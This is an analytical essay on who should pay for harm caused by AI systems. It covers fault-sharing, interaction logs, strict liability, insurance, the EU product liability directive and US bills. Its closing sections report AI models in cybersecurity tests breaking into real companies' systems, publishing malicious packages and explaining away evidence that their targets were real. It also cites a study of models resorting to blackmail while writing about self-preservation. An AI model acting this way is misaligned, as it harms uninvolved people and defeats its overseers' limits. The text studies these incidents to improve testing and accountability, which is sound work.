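But Elm's own choices may have made the hospital's decision predictable. If the limit raised 200 alarms a day and only one a month was real, Elm should have expected tired customers to switch it off. Elm could have made the alarms more accurate, let customers raise the limit but not remove it, or asked for a second signature. A deployer that secretly retrains a model to remove its refusals, in breach of its contract, is much harder to anticipate. Even then, a developer that hosts the retrained copy can test it before anyone uses it. If the deployer downloaded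 the weights, the developer can't test the copy, so an evaluator should look at the developer's decision to release them.

Several companies may have changed the same model. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts draw a graph of the people, organisations and AI systems involved and trace the cause of the harm through it. The graph includes the developer, whoever fine-tuned the model, the deployer and the user. It would at least stop a court from overlooking a company that retrained the model a year earlier and had no contact with the victim, but someone still has to judge how careless each party was.

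### The driver in the test car

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The system had failed to classify her correctly. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been streaming a television show. Htin reports that Uber reached a settlement with the family and that prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. In 2023, the driver pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment and received probation.

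The driver was plainly at fault, and was the only person who could have braked in the last few seconds. But Uber had far more control over whether the driver would need to intervene at all. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention and criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. Uber had recently cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and the car's factory-fitted emergency braking did not work while Uber's computer was driving. Uber, unlike the driver, could have changed any of this before the trip.

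Htin calls the driver a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for a badly designed system. He adds that people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works. In a 2016 experiment he cites, a robot guided people through a simulated fire, and they all followed it towards a blocked exit, although it had malfunctioned earlier and a marked exit was available. Uber should have expected some drivers to be inattentive, even if it could not know which ones. Uber faced the investigators' criticism and reached a settlement, but only the driver received a criminal penalty.

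Elm's nurse may have been in a similar position. Suppose the model makes a dangerous error once in 2,000 prescriptions, and the nurse has to approve 200 a day. The nurse will see about one such error every ten days. If a proper check takes three minutes, 200 checks take ten hours, longer than an eight-hour shift. The hospital set the quota, and either the hospital or Elm could have worked out that nobody could check that many prescriptions properly in a shift. In that case, the nurse's signature is poor evidence that anyone had a real chance to catch the mistake.

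Some supervisors have much less excuse. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. Looking up a case is quick and part of a lawyer's job, so the lawyers could have prevented the problem most easily. Yao would shift some responsibility to the developer if its product had presented invented cases as ones it had retrieved from a database.

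Htin wants deployers to design the supervisor's task around what people can do. For example, a judge might have to write down a view of the defendant before seeing the computer's risk score. He also argues that developers are generally the cheapest avoiders, because making a model understandable once costs less than having every customer check its output. This is plausible for warnings and displays of uncertainty, but less convincing for the model's inner workings, since Htin himself says that removing every rare error from a large neural network is extremely difficult.

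### Splitting the bill

Suppose a victim loses $10 million and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to a user who has no money, 25% to the deployer and 15% to the developer. The rule for dividing liability determines how much each company pays and how much the victim receives.

| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party pays only for its own share of the fault | $1.5 million | $2.5 million | $4 million |
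| Joint and several liability | $3.75 million | $6.25 million | $10 million |
| The developer pays for everything | $10 million | Nothing | $10 million |

Dividing damages by fault makes each party pay in proportion to its blame, but when one party can't pay, the victim bears that share of the loss. It also works badly when one party meant to do harm. A jury might reasonably put 95% of the fault on a gunman and 5% on a careless company, which would then have little reason to guard against gunmen. For this reason, some American courts refuse to compare carelessness with deliberate wrongdoing.

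Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole amount from any party at fault, and that party can then seek contributions from the others. The table assumes that the two companies split the user's share in proportion to their own fault. If the deployer also went bankrupt, the developer would pay all $10 million for 15% of the fault. That is hard on the developer, but otherwise the loss would stay with a victim who may not have been at fault. The rule also lets a court assess blame separately from compensation, because each party's percentage of fault remains on record even when one company pays the full amount.

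Putting all the liability on one party reduces disputes and gives that party a full incentive to take care, as in Holmström's analysis. The other parties have no such incentive unless a contract creates one. Elm could charge hospitals more for switching off the limit, but it can't negotiate with a stranger who is trying to bypass its safeguards. Concentrating liability therefore works better for a company that builds and runs its own chatbot than for Elm, whose customers control important settings.

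### Can logs divide the fault?

All the rules that depend on fault need evidence of who did what. Yao proposes that courts rely mainly on the interaction log, a timestamped record of what the user asked, what the agent did and what anyone approved. A court would take the harmful step and ask four questions:

- Had a person given the agent an overall goal?
- Does a chain of recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful one?
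- Was the harmful step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
- Did the agent cross a high-risk line, such as making a binding commitment, without asking for confirmation?

Yao compares an agent that pursues the user's goal by means the user never approved to an independent contractor. People who hire a contractor are generally not liable for the contractor's methods, so responsibility would tend to fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent its powers. If the agent drops the user's goal and pursues another, Yao would free the user of responsibility and hold the developer strictly liable.

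The method works well on one of Yao's own examples. A man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the Davos forum. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The sponsorship served his goal, but he had not approved the expense. The log would show whether the agent had a spending limit and whether it had asked him first. If he had knowingly given it unlimited authority to spend, he would share the fault.

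It helps much less with the Florida suit. The user asked questions and the chatbot answered them, so the log would contain no unauthorised purchase or sudden change of goal. The parties disagree about what OpenAI should have noticed and done. The conversations are essential evidence on that point, but answering the four questions would not settle it. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, much of the important evidence is what employees told one another, which no chat log would contain.

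Logs may also make the person at the end of the process look most to blame. A record from Elm's hospital might show that the nurse approved the tenfold dose in four seconds, but not that she had a quota of 200 a day or that managers had met months earlier and decided to switch off the limit. A court that relied mainly on such a log could treat the nurse as Uber's driver was treated. The court should also ask for staffing records, changes to settings and any warnings that passed between the companies.

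Yao's questions help a court choose which legal rule to apply to each step, but even with a complete log, a jury would still have to decide whether a missing spending limit accounts for 30% of the fault or 70%. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against the outcomes of real cases, and that users may learn to click through requests for confirmation without reading them.

The companies most likely to face a lawsuit also control most of the logs. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company that has kept poor records, or require it to prove it was not responsible. This would give hosted services a good reason to keep complete logs. It would have less effect on downloaded models, unless courts also ask whether the developer was careless to release the weights and so give up its logs.

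## Liability without fault

Under strict liability, a court does not have to decide how careful a developer was. Supporters of strict liability have to explain why a company should pay for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented.

### Driving carefully, but too much

The economist Steven Shavell gave the best-known explanation in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which separates how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Economists call the second the activity level. In the driving example from *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), care is how cautiously someone drives each mile, and activity is the number of miles. A careful driver who covers twice the distance puts pedestrians at roughly twice the risk.

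Applied to AI developers, the argument has five premises:

1. Some risk remains after a developer has taken reasonable care.
2. The size of that risk depends on whether the developer releases its model and how widely people use it.
3. Courts in negligence cases examine how carefully the developer acted, and seldom ask whether the release was worth having at all.
4. A careful developer therefore pays nothing for the remaining harm, and has no financial reason to consider it when deciding what to release.
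5. If the developer had to pay for that harm, it would release only when its gains exceeded the expected loss.

Even with the command limits installed, Dogwood's factory agent has a 1% chance of wrecking $150 million of other people's machinery, an expected loss of $1.5 million. Suppose releasing it would earn Dogwood $1 million after all other costs but before any damages, and benefit nobody else. The release would do more harm than good. Under negligence, Dogwood would still release the agent, because it has been careful and so would not owe damages. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $500,000, so it would not release the agent.

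The same reasoning applies to growth. Cedar has 0.125 unavoidable incidents per million conversations. If each incident does $400,000 of harm, every extra million conversations costs other people $50,000 on average. Under strict liability, Cedar would have to pay that amount, so it would stop seeking extra conversations that earned it less than $50,000 per million.

The third premise can be challenged. Ramakrishnan's diet-drug case suggests that releasing a product can itself be negligent, and a court that applied this reasoning to Dogwood would reach the same result as strict liability. But the court would need to know the agent's overall value to everybody. A court may be able to judge this for a drug too harmful for anyone to take, but it is hard to imagine a jury deciding that Cedar's last 20 million conversations were not worth having.

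### When other people benefit

The fifth premise works only if the developer receives most of the benefit of its product. Suppose Dogwood still earns $1 million, but other people gain as well.

| Dogwood earns | Others gain | Is the release worth its $1.5 million risk? | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Nothing | No | Releases | Does not release |
| $1 million | $1 million | Yes | Releases | Does not release |
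| $1.6 million | $0.4 million | Yes | Releases | Releases |

In the middle row, strict liability stops a release that would have left people $500,000 better off overall. The last row shows how Dogwood might avoid this by raising its price until it receives more of the benefit. A company selling to factories can probably do that, but it is much harder for a developer that gives its model away, or whose model helps scientists make discoveries that anyone can use.

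The strength of Shavell's argument also depends on who is at risk. If the machinery belongs to Dogwood's customers and they understand the danger, they will pay less for the agent, so Dogwood bears the expected loss through a lower price whatever the legal rule. Trout likewise finds that markets give companies some incentive to avoid accidents to their own customers. Shavell's argument is strongest for strangers, such as the companies that AI models broke into during security tests, and for customers who underestimate the risk.

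### Answering for more than one controls

Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for precautions that no court would expect. Suppose Dogwood could spend $600,000 on research that would cut the remaining risk from 1% to 0.4%, preventing an expected loss of $900,000. Under negligence, Dogwood already owes nothing for that loss, so the research would not save it any money. If the research succeeded, courts might start to expect the new precaution from every developer. Under strict liability, Dogwood would have to cover the loss itself, so the $600,000 of research would save it $900,000 in expected damages.

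Similarly, Robert Simons, who studies management control, found that firms often hold managers accountable for more than they control. For example, a manager may answer for customer satisfaction without being in charge of the product, the delivery or the call centre. Simons calls this difference between accountability and control an "entrepreneurial gap". Managers who cannot reach their targets with their own resources have to persuade colleagues to help or find new ways of working.

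This weakens the assumption that accountability should always stop where control stops. But a firm can lower a target that turns out to be impossible, and a manager who misses one usually loses a bonus, while a developer that failed to find a solution could owe $150 million. The method also depends on a solution existing. If no research could reduce Dogwood's remaining risk, making Dogwood pay could still affect whether it released the agent, but would not make the agent safer.

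### Proof and compensation

One argument for liability without fault is that victims struggle to prove negligence when most of the evidence is in the developer's files. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on AI risk, treats this burden as impossible. That is too strong as a general claim, since courts can order companies to hand over documents. But the difficulty of proving negligence can still change what a developer does.

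Suppose victims could prove Dogwood's carelessness only one time in three. If Dogwood left out the command limits, the 3% chance of a $150 million accident would cost it an average of $1.5 million in damages, which is less than the $2 million price of the limits. Under strict liability, installing the limits would cut its expected damages from $4.5 million to $1.5 million, saving more than they cost. Victims would still have to show that Dogwood's agent caused the accident, which may be difficult if several systems were running.

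The argument from compensation concerns who can best bear a loss. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), after a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, Justice Traynor of California's supreme court argued that the cost of such an injury may overwhelm the injured person, while a manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost among its customers. This reasoning applies to cases that negligence law does not cover, including the 50 patients in a thousand whom a good screening tool would still misdiagnose.

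Spreading losses does not require the developer to pay. Public health systems and compensation funds also spread losses, often without a lawsuit, and some European countries have schemes for people harmed by medicines that were not defective. A fund paid for by general taxation would help the victim but would not address Shavell's problem, because Dogwood's costs would be the same whether or not it released the agent.

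### What insurers could add

Insurance would remove some of the luck from strict liability. Alder and Birch created the same risk, so a well-informed insurer would charge them the same premium, even though only Alder injured somebody. Each company would pay for the risk it created, and the insurer would compensate Alder's victim.

But insurance also creates moral hazard. Insurers can respond by inspecting companies' safety practices, charging riskier companies more, requiring deductibles, or refusing coverage. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, asks when these measures reduce harm by more than the insurance increases it. Some insurers have spread good safety practices and paid for research, while others have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

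Trout thinks insurers could do the most good with catastrophic risks to outsiders, where customers put little pressure on companies and managers tend to be overconfident. Trout would require a few major developers to buy cover from a specialised insurer, ideally one they owned jointly. A developer could not set up its own insurance subsidiary instead, because it might then be insuring itself.

Insurance would be difficult to price. If an estimate of a 1% risk could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the fair premium to cover a $150 million accident could be anywhere from $150,000 to $15 million.

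### Losses larger than the developer

Strict liability gives weaker incentives to a company that could not pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose the agent would earn Dogwood $3 million, or $1 million after the cost of the command limits. The table shows Dogwood's expected profit if victims can prove everything they need to.

| Dogwood's assets | Rule | Release with the limits | Release without them | What Dogwood does |
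|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million or more | Negligence | $1 million | −$1.5 million | Releases with the limits |
| $150 million or more | Strict liability | −$0.5 million | −$1.5 million | Does not release |
| $80 million | Negligence | $1 million | $0.6 million | Releases with the limits |
| $80 million | Strict liability | $0.2 million | $0.6 million | Releases without the limits |

With $80 million in assets, Dogwood protects the public less under strict liability than under negligence. Under negligence, it adopts the limits because they cost $2 million and eliminate its expected liability of $2.4 million. Under strict liability, it leaves them out because they would only reduce its expected liability to $0.8 million, saving $1.6 million, which is less than they cost.

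Compulsory insurance for the full $150 million would correct this if the insurer could check for the limits. A fair premium would be $1.5 million with the limits and $4.5 million without them, and Dogwood would lose money on the release either way. Strict liability for very large harms therefore depends heavily on whether developers have enough money or insurance to pay.

### Useful products, hidden evidence and blameless payers

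Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, worries that liability could deter useful products. He points out that American law limited liability for Covid vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers, and that software companies have long disclaimed it in their contracts. Some valuable industries did develop with this protection, but his examples don't establish how many would have failed without it.

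Ball would rather let AI companies and their customers divide foreseeable risks by contract, and give developers a shield from lawsuits in return. A reader replied that the central problem is the injured third party, who is not part of the contract. Somebody has to bear that person's loss, so leaving it with the victim is also a policy choice. Ball's proposal allows contracts to provide for third parties, but the two companies negotiating one have little reason to be generous to a stranger unless the law makes them.

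Liability for careless developers is easier to justify than liability for careful ones. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay when it did nothing wrong, which seems unfair to anyone who thinks people should answer only for what they control. It is less unfair if payment carries no accusation. A court could order a developer to pay for damaged machinery as a cost of running its business, while an auditor reported that its precautions had been good. But a large judgment may hurt a company's reputation whatever the court says about fault, so legislators would need to make clear that having to pay doesn't imply fault.

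A more practical objection is that strict liability could encourage developers to conceal evidence. Ramakrishnan argues that proof of causation would become more costly to developers, so even a careful developer would have a reason to keep fewer logs. Strict liability therefore needs separate duties to keep records and report incidents.

### Europe's new rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. Its preamble describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly. However, developers are not liable under the directive for all the harm they cause, because the claimant has to prove that the product was defective.

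A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A court could decide that a screening tool that halves misdiagnoses meets that standard, and the patients it still misdiagnoses would then receive nothing under the directive.

The directive also allows claims only by individuals, and only for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the destruction of personal data files. They cannot claim for purely financial loss or for damage to property used exclusively for work. The owners of Dogwood's wrecked factory machinery would therefore have no claim under the directive, even if the agent was plainly defective.

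The directive covers software whether people download it or use it online, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It does not count information as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice applied the older rules to a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot developer might try the same defence. A claimant could reply that the chatbot is software, and that giving dangerous advice is a failure of that software.

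Free and open-source software is exempt if the developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. If another company builds it into a commercial product, that company is liable for the software's defects. Courts may have to decide whether a large developer that gives away model weights to attract customers is acting commercially.

### Control that continues after the sale

The directive's definition of control fits hosted AI models well. A product remains within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The manufacturer also controls components and connected services that it supplies or agrees to let another company supply. Making a connection technically possible does not by itself count as agreement.

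Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. They lose that defence if the defect came from an update under their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A developer that hosts its own chatbot would therefore be liable for a fault it introduced in June, even if the version it launched in March was safe.

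A developer that publishes its model's weights may have less control over the copies, but it is still liable for defects present at release unless the exemption for free software applies. It can therefore reduce its later duties by giving up its ability to correct the model. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* explains that anyone else who substantially alters the product outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable, except for harm caused by a part the alteration did not affect.

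Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after the deadline may bring a product already on sale under the new rules. This could matter more for chatbot developers than for makers of products that are rarely updated, because developers update popular chatbots often.

### What science could have revealed

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on sale or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. Countries can withdraw this defence for some products under certain conditions.

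The defence depends on the general state of knowledge, so a developer cannot rely on its own failure to read published research. For a hosted model, knowledge gained after launch also counts. If researchers published a new jailbreak in April and the developer had done nothing by June, it could hardly argue that the weakness was still impossible to discover.

AI developers and claimants will probably disagree about what has to be discoverable. A developer may say that science could not have revealed why its model would give one particular dangerous answer, while a claimant may say that anyone who tested the model could have discovered its tendency to give such answers. The claimant's broader description seems better, as it does for foreseeability in negligence. But if courts accepted the developer's narrower one, the defence would restore much of the protection that careful developers have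 under negligence.

The rules on evidence favour claimants. They include access to evidence and presumptions of defect and causation, which the manufacturer can rebut, according to HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* (2026). A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant can have the court presume it by showing that it is likely.

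Each EU country has to write these rules into national law. Jones Day reports that Germany, Finland and Slovakia were among those that had published draft laws by June 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that many countries were making little progress and that the drafts differed, even though the directive mostly forbids stricter or weaker national rules. A victim generally cannot sue a private company under a directive, so if a country misses the deadline, its courts will have to apply existing national law, reading it as far as possible in line with the new rules.

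### What Congress is considering

American product liability is often less strict than it sounds. Ball explains that under influential guidance from 1998, judges assess a product's design by comparing its risks and benefits, which is close to a negligence standard.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley, would let victims sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. They could also sue over an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if the developer had "exercised all possible care". The bill defines design to include unexpected skills and behaviours, so a developer could not easily argue that a surprising ability was separate from its product. Complying with safety regulations would count as evidence in the developer's favour but would not guarantee that it won.

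The bill covers financial and emotional harm, unlike most negligence law. It would also let a court hold the deployer liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. That protects victims, but a small company may not expect to be liable when its supplier has gone bankrupt.

Hawley has defended the bill by asking why parents can sue over a defective toy car but not over AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Bexis (2025), on a blog about defending drug and device makers, objects that the bill's findings of fact appear to rely on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found anyone liable. The bill went to committee and does not appear to have passed either chamber.

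The break-ins by AI models renewed the debate. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a new bill that falls short of the strict liability his words suggest, because it would make companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. Paul Ohm, a law professor at the hearing, did urge Congress to make developers strictly liable. The next day, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced their bill, which also provides for criminal liability.

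A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators had a separate draft in September that included a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Senate draft would therefore not hold careful developers liable for residual risk, and it would also override state AI laws.

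The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better. Legal experts told Eastland that those laws may be too weak and that few precedents settle who should pay. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) defends relying on general law, on the grounds that legislators cannot predict how technology will develop and large companies tend to shape rules written for their industry. These are good reasons to avoid detailed technical requirements, but a short rule about who pays for harm requires much less prediction.

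### Bills that shield developers

Other proposals would protect developers from some lawsuits. According to NBC News, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would give developers some protection from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI at work, if the developers disclose enough about their systems. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct, and the professionals would remain responsible for the advice they give. A federal framework described by The Fulcrum would free developers of responsibility when third parties misuse their tools. Illinois's SB 3444, as proposed, would protect developers of the most powerful models from liability for catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

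A shield could encourage developers to publish information they would otherwise withhold for fear of lawsuits, and it gives them a clear standard to meet. But publishing a report about a danger does not reduce the danger. If Dogwood could win protection by disclosing that it had left out the command limits, it would save $2 million and expose others to another $3 million of expected loss.

Ball suggests protecting companies from liability if they meet recognised safety standards. This would be better if the standards required the precautions themselves, and they would also have to keep up with new dangers. Even then, companies would have no reason under this protection to do more than the standards require, and victims of the remaining risk would need another source of compensation.

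### A special rule for catastrophes

Some proposals would reserve strict liability for the largest harms. The Future of Life Institute's model bill applies when a very powerful AI model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or major disruption to critical infrastructure. Dogwood's $150 million accident would fall outside it. But the bill can count harms together over 12 months, so it might cover a chatbot that contributed to 100 separate deaths in a year.

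Deployers and users would be exempt from this new liability. For five years, a developer that posted its weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving any copy, even one it no longer controlled. Victims could still bring ordinary negligence claims for smaller harms.

In a 2024 paper on lessons from nuclear power, Trout proposed that AI developers bear strict, limited and exclusive liability for catastrophic accidents and be required to buy insurance. Limited liability would cap what a developer could owe, so insurers would know the most they might have to pay. Under exclusive liability, victims could sue only the developer, which would avoid disputes among suppliers and spare several companies from insuring the same risk.

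American nuclear operators work under similar rules. Each buys private insurance and promises to contribute to a shared pool if any reactor has a serious accident. Together, these provide about $16 billion. The shared pool gives each operator a financial interest in the safety of the others, which AI developers largely lack. But nuclear operators also need licences and undergo detailed inspections, so insurance is only part of what keeps them careful.

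The cap has a serious drawback because it weakens the incentive to take precautions. If the law limited Dogwood's liability to $80 million, Dogwood would release the agent without the command limits even if it were rich, just as it would with only $80 million in assets. The insurer would have the same limited incentive to prevent the accident. A cap may be necessary to get any insurer to cover a catastrophe, but somebody else then has to insist on the safeguards and pay the victims whatever the capped fund does not cover.

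## Testing for luck by re-running a model

Investigators can closely recreate the situation in which an AI model failed and see how often it fails again, which they can't do with a careless driver's crash. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next word and usually picks one partly at random, so the same conversation can continue in many ways. In a method called resampling, a developer that has kept the log and the model's weights restores the conversation up to a chosen point and lets the model continue from there, as many times as it likes.

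Suppose Alder reruns its chatbot 1,000 times from the message just before the dangerous answer. If three reruns produce dangerous advice, the injured user was unlucky, because the model nearly always handles that conversation safely. If 700 do, the answer was typical of the model, and luck affected only whether somebody had that conversation.

If a share p of n reruns is harmful, the margin of error is about 2√(p(1 − p)/n), or three percentage points when 700 of 1,000 reruns are harmful. Finding no harmful answers doesn't show that the model never gives them. A model that gives a dangerous answer 0.3% of the time has a 5% chance of giving none in 1,000 reruns, but would give about 3,000 in a million such conversations.

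Resampling measures only one of the two chances that make up a risk:

chance of harm = chance that the situation arises × chance that the model does harm in it

Re-running a model in a particular situation measures how likely it is to fail there, but not how likely that situation was to arise. A model with a bad tendency can have no recorded failures because the situation that would trigger one has not yet come up.

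### Changing one piece of evidence

Investigators can also use reruns to test what caused a harmful act. They change one line of the log, keep the rest the same, and compare how often the act follows with and without the change. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the changed line affected how likely the act was.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but the reasons they write may not be what drives the action. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied test scenarios in which models resort to blackmail. Some models had written about preserving themselves, but resampling showed that these sentences had little effect on whether blackmail followed. The paper also found that inserting hand-written text into a model's reasoning had small and unstable effects compared with choosing among continuations the model had produced itself. An edit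 that leaves the action unchanged is therefore weaker evidence about what drove the action than an edit that changes it a lot.

### Four incidents during tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

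Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of hidden text. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In four runs of another test, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target.

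An unreleased research model lost its target partway through, looked for another and broke into an unrelated organisation's system before stopping. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up eight times, but the command to do so did not work. It eventually entered a stranger's machine and read one person's private information.

Three parties contributed to these incidents:

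- Irregular, the outside company, built the test environments, in which a misconfiguration left the internet connection open. It also chose the fictional company name that matched a real website. One of the environments shut down its target machine after 24 hours, while the research model was still working on it.
- Anthropic shared in the misunderstanding about internet access. It set no limits on where the models could search, did not watch the runs in real time, and had a fault in its own software that kept the early Opus 4.6 from giving up. In August, Anthropic said it had largely relied on a single layer of defence.
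- The models attacked systems without checking whether they had permission. Two of them also explained away strong evidence that they were on the real internet. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so the models had many chances to stop.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. This low rate is weak evidence that the intrusions were flukes, because many of the other runs probably never gave a model a real company to attack. The rate combines the two chances in the formula, so it is a poor guide to what a model tends to do when it has a real company to attack.

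### The July diagnosis

On 30 July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developer intends). The models had been told that there was no internet access, so they arguably had reason to think that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. But Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour.

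By 31 August, Anthropic was describing an operational failure and two problems in the models. The September assessment called the model problems biased reasoning (reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (being willing to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task).

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* takes a view closer to the July one, calling the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. This view has a good argument behind it, since Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if Irregular's environments had been sealed. But in many accidents with several causes, removing one cause would have prevented the harm. If the hospital's dose limit had been on, Elm's patient would have been safe, but Elm's model would still have suggested ten times the right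 dose.

A separate incident at the AI Security Institute (AISI) is stronger evidence against blaming only the supplier. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so nobody had misconfigured the connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI found such actions in ten of 122 runs across several models, so they occurred in one of the 79 runs with other models. The task and the open connection were the same, so the choice of model made a large difference.

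### What changed the diagnosis

In July, Anthropic inferred the models' beliefs from what they wrote. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Three kinds of test changed its view of Mythos 5.

In one test, Anthropic took the computer responses that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated the evidence as real in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence but usually did not do so during the task.

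In another test, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead with the plan in about 45% of reruns, with or without the added evidence. If a false belief that the target wasn't real had been the main cause, correcting it should have made the harmful act rarer.

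Mythos 5's belief about whether the machine was on the public internet did make some difference, but the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic inserted an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet, no rerun published the package by the original route, although 22% looked for a simulated way to do it.

Anthropic also tried reminding the model to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that a model carries on partly because it has already started.

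The same method gave a different result for Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. Further proof that the company was real did not change how often the model engaged with the company's system. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted cut that rate from 69% of reruns to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. A direct instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero.

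This result is also evidence about Anthropic, which wrote the prompt. Opus 4.7 seems to have lacked a clear statement of what it was allowed to attack. Similarly, when Anthropic gave the research model a working way to abandon a broken task without penalty, the model used it in every rerun within four steps of losing its target. The September diagnosis is better supported than the July one, but these reruns also show how much a better-designed test would have helped, even with the same models.

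### The model that stopped

The research model had looked encouraging because it was the newest of the three models in the July report and the only one that recognised a real company and stopped on its own. Anthropic wrote that this fitted a pattern of more advanced models behaving better, but said it would need more tests to be confident.

Anthropic reran the model from the moment it recognised the company, letting it take up to ten more actions each time. The model stopped in 5.5% of reruns. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, so recognising a real company did matter, but it was seldom enough to make the model stop.

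The original ending was therefore probably lucky, at least in its timing. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would be more likely than not to stop within about 130 actions, and 90% likely within about 400. But the reasoning that led the model to continue after one warning may also lead it to continue after the next, and it could then go on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which possibility is closer to the truth.

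The optimism in July was based on the outcome of a single run, which may have been luck. Coaches who mark a player down after a narrow loss also judge by one result, but too harshly. An evaluator can correct this mistake by re-running the model to see how else the run could have ended.

### Four runs in five

Reruns from the middle of an incident start with everything the model has already done, so Anthropic also built a similar situation from scratch. The model could solve the task only by going outside the permitted scope, on a realistic but simulated internet. Severely harmful actions included breaking into a third party's system, planting a malicious file and deceiving a person.

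Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. If each rate comes from 150 runs, the margins of error are about six to eight percentage points. The gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is then too large to be chance, but the two-point difference between the newer models is within the margin of error.

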